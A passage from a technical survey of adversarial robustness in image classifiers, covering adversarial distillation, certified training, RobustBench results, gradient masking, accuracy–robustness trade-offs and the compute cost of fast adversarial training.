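*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) suggests a reason why confidence does harm. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network on attacked CIFAR-10 training images at the point where it was most robust. All 60 MobileNetV2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 images. The equivalent number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for Wide ResNet-34-10. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture.

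The teacher's confidence on these images determines how hard training pushes the student to fit them. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes, and the student gives each 50% because it can't find a robust pattern in an attacked image. If the teacher also gives each 50%, the gradient is zero and training on the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 99% to one class, the gradient for that class is −0.49. It reaches zero only when the student's output matches the teacher's, and the student can match it only by memorising accidental details of the image. An attacker can then exploit those details to fool the student on other images.

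Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified model, a two-layer student built so that it cannot detect one of two useful features in the data. If the teacher is uncertain about images that contain only the undetectable feature, the student's robust error on new images with the other feature approaches zero. If the teacher is confident about them, that error stays at about one half or more, as it does in adversarial training without a teacher. Real networks have no such built-in limitation, so the argument for them depends on experiments.

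A very confident teacher supplies almost the same labels as standard adversarial training, so one check is to compare the results of the two methods. In the 2025 experiments, ResNet-18 students of the ineffective Wide ResNet-28-10 teacher reached 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with ARD and 40.6% with RSLAD, compared with 40.9% for standard adversarial training.

In a second test, Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. It still reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on those images, and its robust accuracy on test images followed the same course as with the correct labels. The correct labels had therefore helped almost no more than shuffled ones. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images badly damaged robustness. Both results agree with earlier work by Lee, Lee and colleagues that traced robust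 overfitting to hard images.

They also varied the perturbation budget. A smaller budget leaves fewer unlearnable images, so the choice of teacher should matter less. The table gives the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy at each budget, with the number of unlearnable images in brackets. Entropy measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability over the ten classes. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and 2.3 when all ten get equal shares.

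| Teacher | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 2/255 (38) | 4/255 (642) | 8/255 (5,217) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1.91 | 80.2% | 72.0% | 55.5% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 1.58 | 81.4% | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 0.87 | 79.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.20 | 79.5% | 65.5% | 41.9% |

The gap between the best and worst student grew from 2 points at the smallest budget to nearly 14 at the largest, as the explanation predicts.

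Confident teaching is the best supported of the three explanations because changes to confidence, labels and budget all had the expected effects. Capacity also matters, since larger networks have fewer unlearnable images. But capacity alone doesn't easily explain the result for the ResNet-18 teacher in the earlier table, because a student with the same architecture can represent anything the teacher can. A student's failures must also depend on its training data and method. It is also unclear why some robust networks become so confident.

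Overfitting in the teacher may limit how much robustness the student inherits. When Lee and Chung distilled a ResNet-18 into an untrained ResNet-18, using the teacher's most robust checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, while using its final checkpoint increased it. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) also reports that students are most robust when the teacher's training stops early, both with its own method and with RSLAD.

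### Choosing a teacher or correcting for a bad one

Lee and Chung's 2026 paper recommends choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on the images that one adversarially trained reference network gets wrong under attack. Across 19 public teachers, a measure of this kind had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robustness, while the teacher's own AutoAttack score did not help predict it.

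They then compared a high-entropy and a low-entropy teacher using five distillation methods. The high-entropy teacher had the lower AutoAttack score (57.7% against 66.1%), but its students averaged 50.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.7% for the low-entropy teacher's students. Early stopping would reduce this difference. Under PGD, the low-entropy teacher's students lost 7.2 points between their peak and the end of training, while the high-entropy teacher's students lost 0.5. The gap between the two groups was about 6 points at their peaks and 12.5 points at the end of training.

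Lee and Chung's 2025 method, SAAD, is for cases where the teacher is already fixed. It multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image. The weight is 0.69 if the teacher splits its probability evenly between two classes, but 0.08 if it gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly, so images with confident outputs have little influence. The uncertain outputs that get more weight can still be correct. Lee and Chung found that two of the ineffective teachers were right more than 94% of the time on the fifth of images where they were least certain.

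With the Wide ResNet-94-16 teacher, SAAD raised ResNet-18 to 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.9% for IGDM, the best earlier method. SAAD builds on IGDM, which also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes under attack. With the ineffective Wide ResNet-28-10 teacher, SAAD led by 5.6 points, but it also used weight averaging, which the other methods did not. When every method used weight averaging, its lead over IGDM fell to 2.2 points. With an effective teacher, the two methods were almost level, at 52.7% and 52.6%, so choosing a good teacher improved robustness more than correcting for a bad one.

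### Distillation for certified robustness

Distillation can also help train networks whose robustness a program can prove. Adversarial training is poorly suited to this because the loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the resulting networks are hard to verify.

Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound is commonly computed with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class at the last layer exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges are wider than necessary because they ignore how the units vary together,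 and training on them alone lowers clean accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two bounds in a method called AD-CERT:

(1 − α) · KL(T(x), S(x′)) + α · (cross-entropy loss computed from the interval bounds)

The first term is ARD's distillation term at a temperature of 1. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, so the purpose is not compression. The teacher is easier to make accurate because its robustness doesn't have to be provable, and the second term keeps the student's robustness provable. In a common set-up, certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher when the student copied the teacher's output probabilities than when it copied the teacher's internal features. Distillation adds one pass through the teacher for each batch of student training, on top of the attack and the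 interval bounds.

### What distillation costs

Distillation reduces the computation needed to run the deployed model, but usually not the computation needed for robust training. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, MobileNetV2 needed about 1.4% of the Wide ResNet teacher's multiply-and-add operations per prediction. Training it took 41.1 hours on one graphics processor, with or without a teacher, because the PGD attack on the student accounts for most of the computation. Developers must also train the teacher adversarially, unless they can use a public model.

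Distilling on clean images alone took 5.1 hours but gave the unreliable results described above. A faster version of ARD took the same time by using each gradient computation to update both the attack and the student. Its student reached 37.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.4% for full ARD.

Some newer methods need much more computation because every attack step also requires a gradient through the large teacher. At the speeds Lee and Chung measured, 200 epochs would take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD, 41 with SAAD and 171 with IGDM. Peak memory rose from 4.7 gigabytes with ARD to about 27 with IGDM.

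Ordinary robust distillation needs a separate training run for each student, so a manufacturer with ten kinds of device may need ten network sizes and ten runs. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) instead train one large network that contains all the smaller ones. Each student uses a subset of the shared weights, chosen by setting the depth of each stage and two measures of width in each block. With five stages, three possible depths and nine width settings per block, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible students.

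ProARD first trains the largest network with TRADES, then uses it to teach the others with RSLAD's loss. Picking students of random sizes at each step left even the most accurate of 2,000 sampled students about 13 points less accurate than a separately trained ResNet-50. ProARD therefore introduces smaller students in three stages, first varying one width setting, then adding depth, and finally adding the other width setting. This improved accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% over random sampling.

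To choose a student for a particular device, Mousavi and colleagues measured the accuracy and robustness of 2,000 students and trained a small network to predict them for the others. A search program then looks for the best design within the device's computing limit, with no further training. They report a 60-fold reduction in computation. How much a developer saves depends on how many sizes it needs, because each new size would otherwise require a separate run.

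## How robust are adversarially trained models, and how much accuracy do they lose?

The best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). On the same leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, so clean accuracy has risen by about 7 percentage points since 2017 and robust accuracy by about 30.

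In the RobustBench tables by Croce and colleagues, a network by Wang and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. On ImageNet, the top model is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, trained with a method called MIMIR.

| Dataset (ℓ∞ budget) | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Wide ResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
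| | Undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | Wide ResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.0% |

Small networks are much less robust. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report 44.28% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their add-on module, which rescales the values inside the network, raises this to 47.28% and lowers clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%. More data helps more than the module. RobustBench lists a network of about the same size, trained with 100 million generated images, at 58.50% robust accuracy.

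### Three higher figures that do not hold the record

Papers often give the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 75.28%, set by MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network. Within each channel, the operation replaces values close to the channel's average with the average itself, to block the small shifts that an attacker causes. This also makes the operation's gradient zero near the average, so gradient-based attacks get no information from it there.

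RobustBench therefore lists a second result, from an attack that computes the gradient as if the operation left every value unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had used the same method against earlier defences.

| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
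| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adapted attack brings MeanSparse below the network it was supposed to improve. The apparent gain came from gradient masking.

The other two figures come from defences that add random noise to each image before classifying it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add noise and then apply a filter that smooths the image but keeps its edges sharp. With adversarial training, their largest network reached 74.32% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack. A version that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise lowered this to 73.00%, just under the record. Clean accuracy was 90.12%. Stalder and colleagues think gradient masking by the filter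 explains some of the extra robustness they found at larger budgets.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report 76.11% robust accuracy, the highest figure so far, from a network about one-sixtieth the size of the record holder. They took a small network trained with TRADES, froze its weights and inserted tiny networks before each activation function. They trained only these inserted networks, on attacked and noisy images. At test time the system also filters each image 50 times. Robust accuracy rose from 46.99% to 76.11%, with 82.31% clean accuracy.

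Several of Ye and colleagues' own measurements suggest that 76.11% is too high. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.90% to 68.67% when the attacker averaged over 30 noise draws instead of five, and it was still falling at 30. When they also switched off the noise, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.38%, lower than the original model's, so the whole gain depends on the noise.

The gradients from different noise draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.00095 (1 would mean the same direction). If the gradients are similar in length, an attacker would need to average about 1 / 0.00095 ≈ 1,050 draws before the part they share is as large as the remaining error. An attack can work with a rougher estimate, since its many steps average out some of the error, but 30 draws is a weak test of such a model. With the filter on, accuracy levelled off near 80%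 over the same range of draws, and it was 75.69% under a black-box attack. These results are evidence for the defence, but they don't show whether averaging many more draws would break it. RobustBench excludes random defences for this reason, and 73.71% remains the best figure that can be compared with other results.

### How much clean accuracy do robust models lose?

How much accuracy an adversarially trained model loses depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The record holder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.68%, which is 5.8 points below the best undefended model (99.50%) but only 1.1 points below the undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard.

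In July 2026, Niklas Bunzel published *VanillaBench*, which compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. It uses four reference points: the best and the median accuracy from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results; the best accuracy available in the year each robust model appeared; and the accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

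| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Against the best undefended model | Against the median undefended model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

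Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing the robust one. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the two models also differ in architecture and data. The ImageNet reference, CoCa (91.0% accuracy), was trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel also calculated the gaps using only models listed as having no extra data, but the best reference stayed the same on every dataset, so this filter did not remove the problem.

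Matching models by architecture better isolates the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, nobody had published an undefended accuracy for Wide ResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used the figure for Wide ResNet-40-8.

The approximate matches for CIFAR-100 seem to contain an error. Bunzel reports that a Wide ResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match scores 95.34%. He gives that same figure for Wide ResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, while the undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is therefore a better estimate than 17.5 points, although it is based on only ten models.

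Even comparing a robust model with its exact undefended match can understate the accuracy loss, because many of the undefended accuracies come from older training recipes. The newest robust models also learn from millions of generated images, and an undefended network trained on the same data for the same time might score higher than the current match. This difference in training may explain why one robust ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than its undefended match.

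The averages also include many old or weak models. Bunzel's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended one, about half the average gap for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the gap for the ten most robust models is still 21.2 points.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1.

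Suppose there are 900 weak features and η = 0.1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the average's expected value from +0.1 to −0.1, which cuts accuracy to 0.1%. The attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

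To do better than 95% on clean data, a classifier must trust the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker can create exactly this disagreement. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every possible classifier.

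Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust classifiers are hard to learn because they need more training data. In their main example, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but learning it takes many more training images than learning one that is only accurate. For instance, one class might have a hidden pattern of 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the other class the opposite pattern. Each image is its class's pattern plus noise with a standard deviation of 5.

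A linear classifier can use a single labelled image as its weights. New images then score about 10,000 on average towards the correct label, with a spread of about 2,600, so the classifier gets nearly all of them right. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An attacker who can change each value in an image by up to 0.5 can therefore lower the score by about 20,000 and flip nearly every answer. Using the average of 25 labelled images instead cancels most of the noise. The same attack then lowers the score by about 5,800, and nearly all the answers stay right.

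Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this kind of problem, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning method. One example can be enough for clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results fit this account, since clean and robust accuracy rose together when they used more generated images.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether real images resemble the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. In the CIFAR-10 training set, they found that the closest two images from different classes are an ℓ∞ distance of 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 of the 255 pixel levels. Attacks that change each image by up to 8 levels could reduce that gap by at most 16. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfectly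 accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. They concluded that current training methods, rather than the data, cause the loss of accuracy.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because distances within a finite dataset cannot show that the classes themselves are separate. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest of 3,072 differences, so almost any two photographs are far apart. A dataset drawn from the constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that problem can be both accurate and robust. With 900 noisy features, a typical pair of examples would differ by about 4 in some feature, and attacks on both examples could reduce that difference by only 0.4. The proof also relies on a classifier that compares distances to known images, and such classifiers do badly on new photographs.

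Neither side has proved its case for real images, but current models are clearly not at a fixed limit, because several methods still improve both figures at once:

- Huang, Chen and Lin raised a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 92.44% to 93.17% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and from 67.31% to 67.86% robust accuracy, by matching a diffusion model's activations.
- *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean and attacked images and combines their weights. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points.
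- *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports gains of 1.68 points in clean accuracy and 1.32 in robust accuracy over an earlier method, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy can sometimes rise with almost no loss of robustness. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), training a ResNet-18 more often on clean CIFAR-100 images raised clean accuracy from 64.49% to 68.68%, while accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at 18%. But these gains are small compared with the gaps in *VanillaBench*. Robustness itself may also have a ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90%.

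### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recovers some clean accuracy without further training. It runs a robust network and an ordinary one on the same image and averages their probabilities, giving the robust network more weight.

Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 99%. The average is 64% for "cat", which is correct. An attacker then changes the photograph so that the ordinary network gives "dog" 99%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 10%, the average is 51% for "cat" and 46% for "dog", which is still correct. With these weights, the ordinary network can never override the robust one when the robust network's top class leads by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage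 points.

The method therefore works best if the robust network is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks already tend to behave this way. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by transforming the robust network's logits with a formula with three adjustable parameters.

The table compares MixedNUTS with a leaderboard model of the same architecture as its robust half.

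| Dataset | Robust network alone, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

MixedNUTS loses about one point of robust accuracy on each dataset and gains two to eight points of clean accuracy, but it must run two large networks for every prediction. Adaptive Smoothing, an earlier method from the same research group, trains a third network to set the weights for each image. It has slightly higher clean accuracy than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 (95.23%) but lower robust accuracy (68.06%). Adaptive Smoothing's clean accuracy is the highest of the 98 models in that part of *VanillaBench*, although Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with this result.

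### What the loss means for a product that is seldom attacked

A product pays for lost clean accuracy on every ordinary input, but benefits from robustness only when someone attacks it. Suppose that an undefended model fails on every attacked input and that all errors cost the same. A robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if

attacked inputs / ordinary inputs > loss of clean accuracy / robust accuracy

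| Robust model | Undefended alternative | Loss of clean accuracy | Share of inputs under attack at which the two break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 record holder | Wide ResNet-40-8 (95.34%) | 1.7 points | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 record holder | Best undefended model (99.50%) | 5.8 points | 7.3% |
| ImageNet leader | Best undefended model (91.00%) | 12.4 points | 17% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet (64.02% clean, 34.96% robust) | Ordinary ResNet-50 (76.52%) | 12.5 points | 26% |

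Few products face attacks on 2% of their inputs, let alone 26%. A 1.7-point loss in accuracy would cause a service that sorts a million photographs a day to make about 17,000 more mistakes daily, even if nobody attacked it. *VanillaBench* suggests that a two-point loss may be acceptable as insurance against attacks, but that a ten-point loss could make a model unusable in production.

A successful attack might do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, for example in a system that checks identity photographs. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the 2.2% in the first row falls to about one input in 44,000.

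## How much computation does adversarial training take?

Adversarial training also costs far more computation than ordinary training. Nearly all of the extra work goes into the attack.

### The K + 1 rule

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's outputs and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each step of PGD needs another forward and backward pass because changing the image changes the gradient. With K attack steps, an update takes K + 1 passes of each kind, so training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as normal, or 8 times for a seven-step attack and 11 times for a ten-step one. Extra processors can divide up the images in a batch, but the steps of one attack must run in order because each starts from the image produced by the last.

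The rule is slightly pessimistic. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and about half of that goes into the gradient for the weights. An attack needs only the gradient for the pixels and can skip that half. If a forward pass costs 1 unit, an ordinary update costs 3 and an attack step costs 2, so the cost relative to normal training is

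(3 + 2K) / 3 = 1 + 2K/3

For ten steps, this gives 7.7 instead of 11. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the record-holding CIFAR-10 model, counted 9 for their own ten-step training, because TRADES also processes the clean images.

Some measured times are higher than this formula predicts, and others are lower. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed a CIFAR-10 epoch at 13.1 seconds with no extra passes, 25.4 seconds with one attack step and 104.9 seconds with seven. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with one, three, five and ten steps, and the training times fit a line of 258 minutes plus 177 minutes per step. On MNIST, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) measured each epoch at 5.4 seconds plus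 2.65 seconds per step.

| Source | Attack steps (K) | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 | Actual cost relative to no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (operations, not time) | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Johnson and Rim | 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20 |

K + 1 is therefore a good upper estimate for the computation in one update. It can understate the total, because a robust network may need more updates. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training took 55 minutes and ten-step adversarial training took 2,027 minutes, or 37 times as long. The weight updates alone took 214 minutes, almost four times as long as all of ordinary training.

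The later attack steps bring much less robustness than the early ones:

| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 7 hours |
| 3 | 90.0% | 41.4% | 13 hours |
| 5 | 85.2% | 43.6% | 19 hours |
| 10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 34 hours |

Going from one step to three added 19 points and took six more hours, while going from five to ten added 3.5 points and took 15 more hours.

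### Thirty steps on ImageNet

On ImageNet, adversarial training multiplies the computation of a training run that is already large. Kurakin and colleagues had spread even their one-step training over 50 machines. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained against a 30-step attack with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the deeper ResNet-152, or about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. By the K + 1 rule, the same training without an attack would have taken about 160 and 210 GPU-hours.

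These times are for standard networks. Xie and colleagues also added denoising blocks. They had noticed that a perturbation too small to see in the pixels grows as it passes through the network, until the network's internal maps of the image show strong activity where the picture contains nothing relevant. A denoising block replaces the values at each position in a map with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to positions with similar values. Activity that matches nothing else in the image tends to average out. The block then adds the result back to the original map to preserve useful detail.

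Four of these blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under ten-step PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.3%. Blocks of the same size without the averaging helped less, so the gain did not come only from the extra weights. The test attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, so an untargeted attack would give lower robust accuracy. The blocks made no measurable difference in ordinary training.

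Small experiments take much less computation. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as a baseline, for 150 epochs against a ten-step attack. The network reached 84.2% accuracy on clean images and 49.4% under a 20-step PGD attack. At the speed that Wong and colleagues measured for a similar network on one 2018 gaming card, the training would take about six hours, or less on a newer GPU. That is roughly a thousandth of the GPU-hours for the ResNet-152. The CIFAR-10 run processes about a nineteenth as many images, each with about a fiftieth of the pixels, and uses a third as many attack steps on a much smaller network.

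### Free adversarial training

One way to save computation is to use each backward pass twice. A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the pixels and the gradient for the weights together, but standard adversarial training uses only one of them at a time. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses both:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
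2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Move the perturbation by one step to raise the loss, and change the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch as a starting point.

With m = 8, each image gets up to eight attack steps, although the weights change between them. Since each batch produces eight weight updates, training needs an eighth as many passes through the data and takes the same total computation as ordinary training with the same number of updates. The faster version of ARD described earlier uses the same idea.

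Zheng and colleagues instead reused perturbations across epochs. They found that an image attacked in one epoch usually still fools the network in the next, because the weights have changed little. Their method, ATTA, stores each perturbation and resumes from it, so each epoch's single new step adds to the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, one-step attacks accumulated over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack. Random crops and flips would misalign a stored perturbation with its image, so ATTA reverses these changes before storing it. It also regularly discards all perturbations, since those from early training soon become useless. Training to a comparable level of robustness took about two hours instead of 33.

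### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which earlier researchers had abandoned as a training attack. They suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. Their version changes every pixel by a random amount within the budget ε, takes one FGSM step of size 1.25ε and clips the total perturbation to the budget. Each update takes about twice as much computation as one in standard training.

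They also borrowed general methods for training networks quickly. They raised the learning rate steadily and then lowered it, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The first two rows come from earlier work with different network architectures and slightly weaker test attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
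|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original version | 87.3% | 45.8% | 83 hours |
| Free training (m = 8), original version | 86.0% | 46.3% | 13 hours |
| Seven-step PGD, accelerated | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |
| Free training (m = 8), accelerated | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
| One step from a random start, accelerated | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step from the original image, accelerated | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |

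Most of the time saved came from the smaller network and the general methods, which cut seven-step training from 83 hours to 69 minutes, and the resulting model was more robust than before. Using one step instead of seven made training almost six times faster again but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points. When Wong and colleagues ran each method only as long as it needed to reach 45% robust accuracy, one-step training took 6 minutes and the other two took 17 each.

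Earlier FGSM training had been prone to gradient masking, so Wong and colleagues checked for it using an exact solver, which does not depend on gradients. They trained small MNIST networks and used the solver to find the share of images whose classification no attack could change. At a budget of 0.1, the share was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. The solver was too slow for larger budgets or datasets.

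On ImageNet, their one-step training took 12 hours on four gaming cards, or about 49 GPU-hours, while free training took 52 hours on the same machine. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, both methods reached about 43% accuracy under attack, but free training had higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%). Xie and colleagues used a perturbation budget eight times as large, so their compute figure is for a different level of protection.

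### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through one-step training, accuracy under PGD attack can suddenly fall to zero and stay there, as the last row of the table shows. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse in a ResNet-18. Around epoch 23, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

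The shape of the loss around each image explains how both can happen at once. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear around the image. But suppose the loss is 0.4 at the original image, rises to 3.0 a quarter of the way along the FGSM step and drops to 0.2 at the end. FGSM takes one large step past the peak and returns an image with a loss of 0.2. Training on that image barely changes the model, because the loss is already low. PGD takes small steps, so it finds the peak.

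Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the flatness of the loss surface by computing the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point. In the collapsing network, the average cosine fell from 0.95, meaning nearly parallel gradients, to 0.05 within one epoch. The network had reached the same kind of solution that Tramèr and colleagues had found in an ImageNet model.

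Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' view that random starts work because the network needs to see perturbations of many sizes, not only those that move every pixel by the full ε. They trained with PGD but then pushed every pixel's perturbation to the full ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so varied sizes were not essential. They argue instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255, and that the loss surface is closer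 to linear over a shorter distance. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, against 45.6% with a random start.

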